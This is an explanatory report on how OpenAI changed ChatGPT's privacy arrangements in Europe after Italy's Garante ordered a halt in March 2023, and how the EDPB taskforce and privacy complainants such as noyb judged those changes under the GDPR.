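# OpenAI's privacy changes to ChatGPT in Europe, 2023–2024, and how regulators judged them

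## ChatGPT's privacy arrangements before the Italian order of March 2023

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. It runs on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore answer what a user types. Much of that text is about real people. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Over the following year OpenAI reworked ChatGPT's privacy arrangements in Europe while several national authorities investigated the company.

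The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority fined OpenAI, is the fullest record of ChatGPT's privacy arrangements before OpenAI changed them. A court later annulled the decision, but it is still useful because it contains both OpenAI's answers and the authority's reading of them.

### The rules in question

The relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, in force since 2018. A data subject is anyone the data are about, including people who have never used ChatGPT. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, in this case OpenAI.

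Any processing of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public interest or legitimate interests. OpenAI relied on contract for running the service and on legitimate interests for training its models. A contract can hardly cover non-users, who have not agreed to one. Legitimate interests (Article 6(1)(f)) does not require consent, but the controller must weigh its purpose against the interests of the people affected. Those people can also object under Article 21, and the controller must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds. So OpenAI could in principle train on a page that mentions a schoolteacher in Turin without asking her, provided that the balance favoured OpenAI and she could object.

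People can object to the use of their data only if they know about it. The transparency rules therefore require a controller to tell them, in plain language and in a place they can easily find, what it does with their data, on which legal basis, and what rights they have. Data must also be accurate, and the controller must take every reasonable step to correct or delete what is wrong. People can demand both through the rights to rectification (Article 16) and erasure (Article 17). These two rights are hard to apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI told the Garante that the model consists of strings of numbers that link a word to the word most likely to follow it, and is not a database. If ChatGPT invents a conviction for a schoolteacher, there may be no stored entry to correct.

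The accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to prove that it complies. A company that had a sound legal basis in mind but has no document from the time to show it therefore risks being found in breach.

Under the one-stop-shop rule, the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads enforcement in cross-border cases. The rule did not apply to OpenAI in March 2023 because the company had no establishment in the EU.

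### Two flows of data

Personal data reach OpenAI's models by two routes, and a good deal of the later dispute turns on keeping them apart.

The first is pre-training, in which a model learns the general patterns of language from a very large body of text. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large, freely available collection of web pages. It licensed the rest from third parties or produced it itself. By "public" it meant anything openly available on the internet, which excluded social media pages that only registered members can see. OpenAI filtered out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly compile personal information. But it said it could not exclude personal information from the outset, because a model needs it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. The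 filters were therefore designed to reduce the amount of personal data, not to remove all of it. Most of the people whose information remained had no dealings with OpenAI.

The second route was users' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI used what people typed, together with feedback from trainers it had engaged, for fine-tuning, a further round of training after pre-training that adjusts how the model answers. OpenAI said it first detached the conversations from users' accounts, ran a filter to remove personal identifiers, and had human reviewers check that nothing identifiable or sensitive entered the labelled datasets.

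For most purposes, the first flow can be treated as non-users' data and the second as users' data, but there are exceptions. Users' data also appears on the public web, and a user who pastes in a non-user colleague's email adds that colleague's data to the second flow. The practical difference is that OpenAI can show a notice or a setting to someone who is logging in, but has no such opportunity with a non-user such as the schoolteacher.

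### What existed on 30 March 2023

According to OpenAI, since its launch ChatGPT had shown users a pop-up before they could begin to chat. It warned them that ChatGPT could produce incorrect statements and that the company's AI trainers might review conversations to improve its systems, and it asked them not to share sensitive information. OpenAI would train on users' conversations unless they opted out. At first they had to do so by writing to customer support, but in February 2023, as the number of users grew, OpenAI added an online form.

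The privacy policy was weaker. The version in force dated from 14 March 2023 and existed only in English, although the terms of service allowed teenagers to sign up and people all over Europe were using the product. The sign-up process placed the link where users could not read the policy before entering their details. The policy listed the data OpenAI collected and, separately, its purposes, without connecting the two. OpenAI said it used data to "improve" the services and "to conduct research", among other purposes. It argued that these words, applied to the content users typed in, described fine-tuning clearly enough. The Garante replied that practically every online service claims to improve itself, so a reader would not guess that the words referred to training a generative model. That seems right, and it means that the pop-up was, slightly oddly, more informative than the policy. Users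 who read both could learn something about the second flow of data but nothing about the first.

The policy covered only data that OpenAI collected from people using its services, so it gave non-users no information. In its defence, OpenAI cited more than 170 posts, research papers and notices published since 2016, including the documents accompanying GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), which described training on public internet data. But a person with no interest in language models had no reason to look for them. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI confirmed to the Garante that it had at first offered non-users no tool for objecting, and had introduced one after the authority intervened.

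ChatGPT did not check users' ages. The terms of service set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for users under 18, but people could sign up without giving a date of birth. OpenAI provided only an email address for reporting children under 13 who had supplied personal data. It argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification, and that its filters against harmful output protected users of every age.

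OpenAI also launched ChatGPT without having documented its reliance on legitimate interests, though outsiders could not see this. The company and its lawyers began documenting it on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, almost three months after launch. Under the accountability rule, that delay counts against the company whether or not its reasoning was good, and the Garante later included it in its findings.

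### The breach of 20 March

A software fault drew the regulators' attention. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a post on the company's website, traces it to redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch cached user information. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the leftover data was of the type the second request expected, and one user saw another's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased cancelled requests.

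Some users then saw the titles of other people's chats in their own history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. For subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, the exposed data could also include their name, email address, payment address, and the type, last four digits and expiry date of their credit card, but not the full card number. OpenAI said this could have affected 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, but believed that the number whose data another person actually saw was "extremely low". In Italy, 440 people were potentially affected.

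A controller must report a personal data breach to the competent authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. On 23 March OpenAI notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission (the Irish DPC), with a breakdown by country that included the Italian figure. The next day it told the potentially affected users directly. It did not notify the Garante. OpenAI explained that it was about to set up an Irish subsidiary, which it did a few days later, and that it had assumed in good faith that the Irish DPC would pass the information on. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports the Garante's reply that, because the one-stop-shop did not yet apply, OpenAI should have notified the authority of every European country whose residents were affected. The Garante had the stronger argument under the law as it stood that week,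 though OpenAI was plainly not hiding the incident, since it gave the Irish DPC a country-by-country count within three days.

### The emergency order

The Garante opened an investigation after the press reported the breach, and on 30 March its president issued an order under an urgency procedure, which allows the president to act alone when the authority's board cannot meet in time. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. The order provisionally limited OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy and took effect when OpenAI received it. The company had 20 days to report what it had done and offer any justification.

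The breach is not among the order's grounds. In the text the Garante (2023) raised four other concerns:

1. OpenAI gave no information to users, or to the other people whose data it had collected.
2. It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data and using them to train its algorithms.
3. ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, so that OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
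4. Nothing checked users' ages, which left children under 13 exposed to answers unsuited to their development.

These four points vary in strength. The first is too broad, given the pop-up and the policy of 14 March, and the Garante later argued more narrowly that people lacked information about training. The Garante made the second before asking OpenAI for its reasons; its first request for information went out on 4 April. For the third, the Garante had at least run tests, according to its English press release, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*. The fourth was true. An urgent order does not have to prove its case, and this one was expressly provisional.

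OpenAI responded by switching ChatGPT off in Italy. In a notice to Italian visitors, which appears in Security Affairs' *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*, the company promised refunds to everyone in Italy who had bought a Plus subscription in March. It also told the Garante it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI carried out nine measures.

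The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could act against a Californian company because the GDPR covers controllers outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. OpenAI accepted that the GDPR had come to apply to ChatGPT but disputed when. It said it had released the chatbot as a free research preview, with an English-only interface and no thought of Italy as a market, and that its duties began only once people in the EU had discovered the service. The Garante held that the GDPR applied from the time OpenAI offered the service, regardless of when the public discovered it, and that a free online service open to the whole world was an offer to Europeans from 30 November 2022. The date matters because OpenAI had gathered its web text earlier, when in its view the GDPR did not apply to it at all.

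Because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, each national authority could enforce the GDPR against it on its own territory without waiting for the others. This lasted until 15 February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish company took over the service for Europe. In the meantime OpenAI, which had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, received requests for information from many authorities within a very short time.

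### The taskforce

Every authority was free to act, so they risked reaching different conclusions about the same chatbot. They coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which took up the matter on 13 April 2023, two weeks after the order, when the Garante reported to the other members on what it had done. According to the minutes of the *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the members discussed how to keep enforcement consistent and decided to launch a task force on ChatGPT. Membership was voluntary, and the secretariat was to look for participants among the interested authorities. The EDPB (2023) publicly described the task force's purpose as fostering cooperation and exchanging information on possible enforcement actions.

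The EDPB did not tighten this loose arrangement until 16 January 2024. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) quotes the taskforce's mandate, which was to exchange information on the authorities' dealings with OpenAI and their ongoing enforcement work, help coordinate their public statements about that work, and quickly identify issues that needed a common approach. The mandate gave the taskforce no power to decide cases or impose fines, which remained with the national authorities.

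## What OpenAI changed between April 2023 and February 2024

The Garante set its nine measures after a week of talks with OpenAI. The company emailed the authority on 3 April 2023, and its managers met the board by video two days later. It offered to cooperate in letters of 6 and 7 April and asked the Garante to lift the order. The board instead ratified the order on 8 April, and on 11 April it set the terms for suspending it. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to carry out the first seven measures, and the order would be suspended once it had. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign by 15 May, submit a plan for age verification by 31 May and start the checks by 30 September.

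| What the Garante ordered | What OpenAI did | What remained undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how OpenAI trains on their data | Published a notice on training in its help centre and linked it from the privacy policy | Non-users had to know where to look |
| 2. Give users and non-users a tool to object to training on data obtained from third parties | Added an online form for people in Europe | The form demanded detailed evidence |
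| 3. Give them a tool to correct false output about themselves, or to erase the data if correction is impossible | Offered an email address and a form | OpenAI could not promise a correction |
| 4. Show the privacy policy before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages and on a welcome-back screen | Users could continue without opening the links |
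| 5. Stop relying on contract for training on users' data | Named legitimate interests as the legal basis | OpenAI handed over its balancing test only in November, undated |
| 6. Give users an easy way to object to training on their chats | Made its opt-out form more prominent and added a chat history switch | Training stayed on by default |
| 7. Add an age gate that excludes declared minors | Barred under-13s and asked older minors to confirm parental consent | Minors could still enter, and nothing tested their answers |
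| 8. Plan and introduce age verification | Hired the company Yoti to check ages in Italy | The checks did not involve parents |
| 9. Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | Placed an interview and newspaper notices, and put up a web page | OpenAI had not agreed the content, and used neither radio nor television |

On 28 April OpenAI wrote to the Garante that it had completed the first seven measures, and it reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day. The Garante responded with a public statement listing the changes, reproduced in Paganini's *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands* (2023). According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), the Garante acknowledged "the steps forward made by OpenAI" and hoped for more, but said its fact-finding would continue, including within the EDPB's taskforce.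 It also urged the company to deliver the age verification and the campaign, according to The Hill's *OpenAI*.

The Garante welcomed these measures without finding that ChatGPT now complied with the GDPR. It was repeating what OpenAI had told it in a letter of the same date, and would have had little time to check those claims. It had also reserved the right to intervene again if OpenAI carried out the measures badly, and to pursue any earlier violations.

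### Stopping training on conversations

By the end of April 2023, users had a new way to keep their conversations out of training, in addition to an opt-out form that had existed since February. OpenAI also made the form easier to find by linking to it from the terms of service, the privacy policy and an FAQ page about data use. The form let users exclude their chats and chat history from the training data without losing access to the history.

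On 25 April 2023, OpenAI added a setting to ChatGPT that let users turn off chat history, according to the law firm Proskauer's note *OpenAI eases procedure to opt out of inputs being used for training*. OpenAI announced the setting for all users, not only those in Italy, in *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*. OpenAI would not train on conversations started after a user turned history off, and they would not appear in the sidebar. It still kept them for 30 days, looked at them only when it needed to monitor for abuse, and then permanently deleted them. Users could not recover such a conversation once it had closed, according to OpenAI's help page *If I disable history, what happens when the conversation closes?*

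Chat history was on by default, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT adds training data opt out and becomes more business friendly* noted that OpenAI would keep training on the chats of everyone who left it on. People who used ChatGPT for long projects had a good reason to leave it on, since they might want to return to earlier answers. OpenAI had no obvious technical need to link history to training, because its own opt-out form already stopped training without removing history. The switch was quicker to use than the form, as OpenAI said, but people who used it to opt out of training had to give up the history feature.

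OpenAI did not separate the settings for chat history and training until late April 2024. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* recounts an opt-out from training in November 2023 that kept the chat history, but it required hunting for the option and making a specific request to OpenAI. Neither control could undo training that had already taken place.

When it announced the switch, OpenAI also promised a subscription for businesses, ChatGPT Business, under which it would not train on users' data by default. For ordinary users, training was on by default. They gained an option to export their conversations and the other data OpenAI held about them, which made it easier to exercise the right of access but did not affect training.

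### The objection form for non-users

OpenAI introduced a form for objecting to training on data from the web, the first tool it offered to non-users. The Garante's order required a tool for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI opened the form to everyone in Europe. People could reach it from the privacy policy and the training notice, and could also use it to request erasure.

The form was not simple to fill in. ThePrint reported that people had to give detailed personal information, including relevant prompts as evidence of the processing. Some identification is reasonable, because many people share a name. But the schoolteacher in Turin who has never used ChatGPT would first have to use it, or ask somebody else to, and find a prompt that produced text about her. That prompt would be evidence only of ChatGPT's output. The right to object also covers training, but if OpenAI trained on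 a page about her and the model never produces her name, she has no prompt to submit.

OpenAI also told the Garante that website owners could block GPTBot, the program it uses to collect public web pages, by naming it in a file of instructions that such programs read. Owners could block Common Crawl, the main source for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a similar way. Blocking can keep a page out of future collections, but only whoever runs the site can set it up. A teacher named in a school's online staff list, for example, would have to persuade the school to do it.

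### Correction and erasure

The Garante had ordered OpenAI to let people correct false output about themselves, or to erase their data if correction was technically impossible. In April 2023 OpenAI said it could not yet correct inaccuracies and offered a way to have the information erased instead.

OpenAI had softened its position by 23 June, the date of its *Privacy policy* (2023). People could ask for a correction by email, though OpenAI warned that it "may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance". In those cases, they could fill in a form asking OpenAI to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output.

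In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it handled these requests by fine-tuning the model to correct the error where possible. If that did not work, it blocked the person's information from ChatGPT's answers. For example, if ChatGPT invented a conviction for the schoolteacher and fine-tuning did not remove it, OpenAI would stop ChatGPT from giving information about her, including what was true. This would protect her from the false claim without really correcting it.

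At the hearing in April 2024, the Garante asked about people who wanted outdated press reports corrected. OpenAI answered that it told users the date when data collection ended for each version of the model, and that it was considering partnerships with publishers to bring in current news. Users cannot tell from that date alone which statements about a person are out of date.

People could request erasure on a form, giving their reasons, and OpenAI weighed the request against any competing rights. If it accepted the request, it kept the data out of ChatGPT's answers and filtered them out of the training material for future models, but it did not remove them from the model already in use. OpenAI said that text loses its material form once the company has tokenised it, or broken it into the small numbered units that a model processes. On this view, the trained model contains no record to delete.

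OpenAI needed a filter on the answers because the model might otherwise still produce the information. Fine-tuning has a similar limit, since it changes how a model tends to respond without removing the original text's influence on it. A person who wanted more than an answer filter or fine-tuning had to wait for a new model trained on filtered data.

OpenAI simplified how people could make requests. In June 2023 it directed them to their account settings, an email address or a separate form, depending on what they wanted. By November 2024, the date of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2024), it had an online privacy portal that accepted all these kinds of request, with email as an alternative. But its wording on accuracy had become vaguer. OpenAI promised to consider requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models", and no longer said outright that a correction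 might fail. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) has the same wording.

### The information campaign

These forms helped only people who knew about them. The campaign was the one measure designed to reach Italians who would never visit OpenAI's website. The Garante wanted it to run on radio and television, in newspapers and online, and wanted to agree the content beforehand. OpenAI had to use the campaign to tell people that it had probably collected their data for training, and that they could read a notice about this and ask for the data to be erased.

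On 15 May OpenAI reported that it had complied. That day *La Repubblica*'s business supplement published an interview with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, partly about how people could keep their data out of training. OpenAI had also bought space in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* and added a page for users to its website. It had begun work on an educational video, which it hoped to produce with the Garante and release through the authority's channels.

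The Garante replied three days later that it strongly disapproved, because OpenAI had not told it about the campaign or agreed the content with it. It asked for a new plan by 19 May and later extended the deadline. On 23 May OpenAI offered to run messages on national radio and television explaining how it trained ChatGPT, that this involved personal data, and how people could exercise their rights. On 22 June the Garante answered that it lacked the information to judge the planned social media activity, that the press and television plans fell below its expectations, and that OpenAI could not use the Garante's logo.

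OpenAI later called the episode a misunderstanding. It had no marketing department at the time, no communications office in Europe, and about a month to act, and it believed the order already contained the main points of the message. The shortage of time and staff explains why the campaign was small, but not why OpenAI failed to send the Garante a draft. The order plainly required one, and sending it would have taken little effort. Advertising in two newspapers on a single day could also reach only a fraction of the people whose data were on the web. The Garante later treated the failure as a separate violation when it fined the company.

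### The age gate and the Yoti checks

The Garante's two age requirements were inconsistent. The age gate due in April was supposed to exclude anyone who declared an age under 18. The Garante's press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT*, confirmed that new users would have to declare that they were adults. But the age verification due in September had to exclude only children under 13 and older minors without parental consent. If OpenAI had followed both requirements exactly, it would have shut out all minors for five months and then readmitted those aged 13 or over who had parental consent.

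From the start, OpenAI used a loose age check that relied on users' own declarations. New users had to enter a date of birth. OpenAI blocked sign-ups from anyone whose stated age was under 13 and required those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent or guardian had consented. Existing users in Italy clicked a button on a welcome-back screen to confirm that they were either over 18, or over 13 with parental consent. The Garante listed both arrangements in its statement of 28 April without objecting to them.

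This was less than the Garante had ordered, though the difference in protection may have been small. A stricter age gate would also have relied on what users declared, and children could have lied about their birth year under either one. The looser gate at least matched OpenAI's terms of 14 March 2023, which already admitted teenagers with a parent's permission.

Age verification took longer. On 31 May OpenAI sent the Garante a list of possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, a credit card check combined with another method, and questions to confirm a parent's consent. It pointed out that Europe had no agreed position on age verification. The Garante replied that the company had to choose a suitable solution by 30 September. On 29 September OpenAI told the authority that it had chosen Yoti, a company that checks ages online.

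After a short trial OpenAI revised the plan, and by 20 November users in Italy had three options:

- **Face estimate.** The user took a selfie, from which Yoti estimated their age before deleting the picture immediately. In September OpenAI had given the average error of this method as 1.79 years.
- **Document scan.** The user scanned a passport, driving licence or identity card, and Yoti calculated their age from the date of birth. It deleted the data at the end of the session, or after 25 hours if the user did not finish.
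- **Card check.** Yoti requested authorisation for a temporary payment of £0.30 on a credit card in the user's name.

Yoti told OpenAI only the result and a session number, so OpenAI never received the selfie or the document. This was sensible, since an age check can otherwise create a new collection of sensitive records. But the face estimate was unreliable near the lower age limit. With an average error of 1.79 years, the software could easily mistake a 12-year-old for a 13- or 14-year-old. The checks also did not establish parental consent, although the Garante had asked for a system that kept out minors whose parents had not agreed. OpenAI had suggested questions about consent in May but did not include them among the three options.

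### The privacy policy and the move to Ireland

From April 2023, OpenAI's privacy policy began with a link to a notice entitled "How ChatGPT and our language models are developed". This filled the largest gap in the March version, which contained no information for non-users. In the June version, OpenAI clarified what "improve our services" meant by telling users that it might use what they typed "to train the models that power ChatGPT", and linked to instructions for opting out.

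The change of legal basis was smaller than it looks. OpenAI maintained that it had never relied on contract for training, and that its March policy already mentioned legitimate interests for developing its services. The Garante had found the company's explanation of 6 April confused. The June policy removed the ambiguity by naming legitimate interests as the basis "when we train our models". On 19 May, three weeks after ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI completed its data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. It gave the Garante its balancing test, which was undated, only in November, after the authority had asked for it.

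OpenAI published a new privacy policy for Europe on 15 December 2023, which took effect on 15 February 2024. OpenAI's *Terms of Use updates*, a summary available in Italian and seven other translated languages, lists the main changes, including a table of legal bases and the names of the controllers. The table addressed one of the Garante's complaints about the March 2023 policy, which listed data and purposes separately. It was not very selective, at least in the November 2024 version, where OpenAI listed eight categories of data for communicating with users, including device information and cookies. The Garante had given communicating with users as an example of a purpose that needs only a few details.

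The other change was which OpenAI company provided the service and controlled users' data. In June 2023 the controller was still the American company, OpenAI OpCo, and OpenAI Ireland Limited was only its representative in the EU. From 15 February 2024 the Irish company provided ChatGPT to people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland, and became the controller of their data. Users in the United Kingdom stayed with OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI had emailed users about the change at the end of 2023, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office* (2024). Anyone who did not accept the new terms could delete their account.

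ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted the move as an effort to reduce friction with regulators. That is plausible, although OpenAI was already setting up the Irish company when the March 2023 breach occurred, before the Italian order. The move changed little for users in practice, since training remained on by default and OpenAI continued to process their data on servers in the United States. The legal effect was much greater because the one-stop-shop now applied, with the Irish DPC as OpenAI's lead authority. The Garante could no longer decide alone on violations that continued after 15 February 2024.

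## How the taskforce and complainants judged the changes in 2024

The taskforce of authorities investigating OpenAI adopted its report, their first joint view of ChatGPT, on 23 May 2024, and the EDPB put it online the next day. The taskforce gave preliminary views that did not prejudge any authority's own investigation, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), and it made no finding of infringement.

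Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* quotes the taskforce as writing that its positions "reflect the common denominator" among the national authorities. These positions did not bind an authority with a stricter view. For instance, the Dutch authority had recently said that web scraping, the automated copying of web pages, is almost always unlawful, according to IAPP's *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*.

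The taskforce's report covers investigations from November 2022 to February 2024, according to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* by the law firm William Fry, so some of it applies to ChatGPT before the Italian order and some to the service after OpenAI's changes. The taskforce also drew up a joint questionnaire for authorities to use in their separate investigations of OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. William Fry suggested that other AI companies could use the questionnaire, which is annexed to the report, as a checklist.

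### Scraping and the balance of interests

The taskforce divided ChatGPT's processing into five stages: collecting training data, pre-processing it, training, handling prompts and answers, and training on the prompts. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the taskforce's reason, that each act of processing needs its own legal basis. OpenAI may therefore be allowed to use a conversation to answer the user but not to train on it.

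The first three stages mostly concern text from the web, for which OpenAI relied on legitimate interests. The taskforce neither accepted nor rejected that basis. It described the balancing test and said that safeguards could tip the balance in the company's favour. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, its suggested safeguards included setting precise collection criteria and excluding certain categories of data or certain sources, such as public social media profiles. The taskforce also said OpenAI should delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training.

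OpenAI's existing filters did some of this, but they let some personal data through, and the company's definition of public data still covered social media profiles that anyone could open. In a sentence quoted by DailyAI, the taskforce put the burden of proving that such measures work on OpenAI. The company therefore has to show how much its filters catch, not just list them.

The taskforce was strictest about sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about matters such as health, religion and political opinions unless a specific exception applies. A company needs that exception as well as a legal basis under Article 6. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the taskforce warned that publicly accessible data does not always meet this condition. For example, a local newspaper's report that the schoolteacher in Turin is ill is publicly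 accessible even though she did not publish it herself.

The taskforce conceded that OpenAI could hardly examine every page at this scale, but still expected it to filter out sensitive data during collection or immediately afterwards, before training. Kuru (2024) goes further, arguing that OpenAI cannot in practice obtain explicit consent from everyone whose data are on the web, and that the amount of sensitive data that people have manifestly made public appears to be limited. If that is right, even a convincing balancing test would not make it lawful to train on the remaining sensitive data.

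OpenAI also has to inform people whose data it scrapes. The taskforce accepted that a company may rely on the exemption in Article 14(5)(b) if it meets the requirements. The exemption applies where informing each person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

### Users' conversations

The law firm Ashurst notes in *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* that OpenAI also relied on legitimate interests to train on users' conversations. Users could opt out of this training. The taskforce acknowledged the option but wrote that users should "in any case, be clearly and demonstrably informed" that OpenAI may train on what they type. OpenAI must therefore give clear notice even if it offers an opt-out, and must be able to prove that it did. The taskforce did not say whether the notices OpenAI had introduced since April 2023 were good enough, nor did it say that an opt-out made the training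 lawful.

The taskforce was more definite about fairness, the principle that a company must not process data in ways that are unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. It concluded from this principle that a company may not pass the risks of its business on to data subjects, so OpenAI could not use a clause in its terms of use to make users responsible for their inputs. Anyone who opens a chatbot to the public should assume that people will eventually type in personal data. If those data enter the model and reach somebody else, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that it had prohibited users from entering them.

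The reasoning is strongest for non-users. If a user pastes in an email about a colleague's illness, the colleague has not agreed to any terms, and a clause making the user responsible does not protect her. OpenAI can still ask people not to share sensitive information, as it did in its pop-up from the start, but it must also meet its own duties. The company had described measures to deal with the problem, but the taskforce had not yet examined them.

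### Why a warning does not make an answer accurate

The taskforce accepted that OpenAI processes training data to build a model, not to supply facts about people. But it wrote that ChatGPT's output, including information about individuals, is "likely to be taken as factually accurate by end users", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. OpenAI therefore had to explain that the system works with probabilities and that its text, however fluent, may be biased or made up.

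Such warnings help with transparency, but the taskforce considered them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", Silicon Republic reported. A warning may make a reader more careful, but it does not correct an invented conviction, and the person named in the answer may never learn that anyone asked. OpenAI also could not use the technology's limits as an excuse: "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as quoted by The Decoder.

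The taskforce did not say what would be sufficient. If every false statement about a person is a breach, a chatbot that sometimes invents things could hardly answer questions about people. German law offers a milder standard in a case about Google's autocomplete function, which the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen compares with ChatGPT. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court held that suggestions linking a person's name to negative words infringed that person's rights. Google did not have to check its suggestions in advance, but it had to correct those it knew to be wrong. A similar rule for chatbots would tolerate some errors and judge a company by how it responded to complaints. This was a weakness for OpenAI, because it could not promise a correction.

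The taskforce also observed that OpenAI steered people from rectification to erasure when correction was not technically feasible, and it called it imperative that people can exercise their rights easily. William Fry reads the passage as a demand for further improvement. The two rights serve different needs, since someone who wants ChatGPT to state her profession correctly gains little if it stops mentioning her.

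### noyb's complaint about a date of birth

On 29 April 2024, a few weeks before the taskforce's report, the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, the lawyer and activist who co-founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him instead of responding that it did not have the information.

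Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to give him access to the data it held about him. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024). It said it could filter or block data on certain prompts, such as his name, but only by blocking all information about him. According to datenschutz notizen, OpenAI answered the access request with only his account information and nothing from the training data.

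noyb based its complaint on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) and the right of access in Article 15, and in its announcement it also cited the right to rectification in Article 16. It asked the authority to do four things:

- investigate how OpenAI ensures that personal data are accurate,
- order it to answer the access request in full,
- order it to bring its processing into line with the GDPR,
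- impose a fine.

A wrong birthday does little harm, but it makes a good test because the correct answer is not in dispute and nobody has an interest in keeping the wrong one. The only remedy OpenAI could offer was to block all information about the person, which was out of proportion to the error. That might suit a private person who would rather not appear in ChatGPT at all, but for a public figure it would also remove accurate information that other people have good reason to look up.

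OpenAI's defence was that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research". That was true, but under the taskforce's view, technical impossibility is no legal defence. It is also in tension with OpenAI's statement to the Garante in November 2023 that it first tried to correct such errors by fine-tuning. noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf went further than the taskforce, arguing that a system which cannot produce accurate and transparent results must not be used to generate data about individuals.

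noyb is on firmer ground over access. De Graaf pointed out that a company can keep records of the data it trains on, and so have at least some idea of its sources. Even if the finished model is only strings of numbers, OpenAI assembled the training text before it built the model, and could in principle search whatever it has kept for a name.

noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending in late 2025, about 19 months after noyb filed it. The log records that on 6 September 2024 the Austrian authority considered that the case did not fall within its sole jurisdiction. On 20 January 2025 the Irish DPC passed the case to a complaint-handling unit.

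Olejnik (2023), a Polish privacy and security researcher, filed *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data* with Poland's data protection authority on 29 August 2023, four months after ChatGPT returned to Italy. His complaint was broader than noyb's. It covered access to his data and the lawfulness, fairness and transparency of OpenAI's processing. According to IAPP (2023), it also covered privacy by design, the duty to build data protection into a product from the start. The Polish investigation was still open when the taskforce reported.

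noyb's *Complaint* (2025) to the Norwegian authority, dated 20 March 2025, was narrower. On behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, it alleged that ChatGPT had produced inaccurate output about him in violation of Article 5(1)(d). noyb addressed it to the American company, OpenAI OpCo, although OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had been the controller for Europe for more than a year. In both noyb cases the underlying question is whether OpenAI may offer a service that says false things about people and cannot reliably be corrected.

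### Whether an opt-out comes too late

OpenAI first offered non-users an objection form after it had scraped the web and trained its models. The case against treating such a form as a safeguard is that an objection cannot undo past training. Non-users also have to know that OpenAI probably used their data, which most of them have no reason to suspect. On this view, the form should count for little in the balance of interests because few people could have used it in time.

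OpenAI defended itself by citing its filters and the model's need for some personal information, as well as its objection form. Asking everyone for consent beforehand was also unrealistic, as Kuru's point about consent implies. But these arguments support filtering before training much better than they support objection afterwards, because a filter also protects people who have never heard of OpenAI and so would not know to object.

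The taskforce did not settle whether OpenAI's safeguards were enough to justify relying on legitimate interests. Global Relay complained that key legal issues remained unresolved a year after the taskforce began work. But the taskforce had no power to decide cases, and the national investigations were still running. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the taskforce's report when Reuters asked, according to ThePrint.

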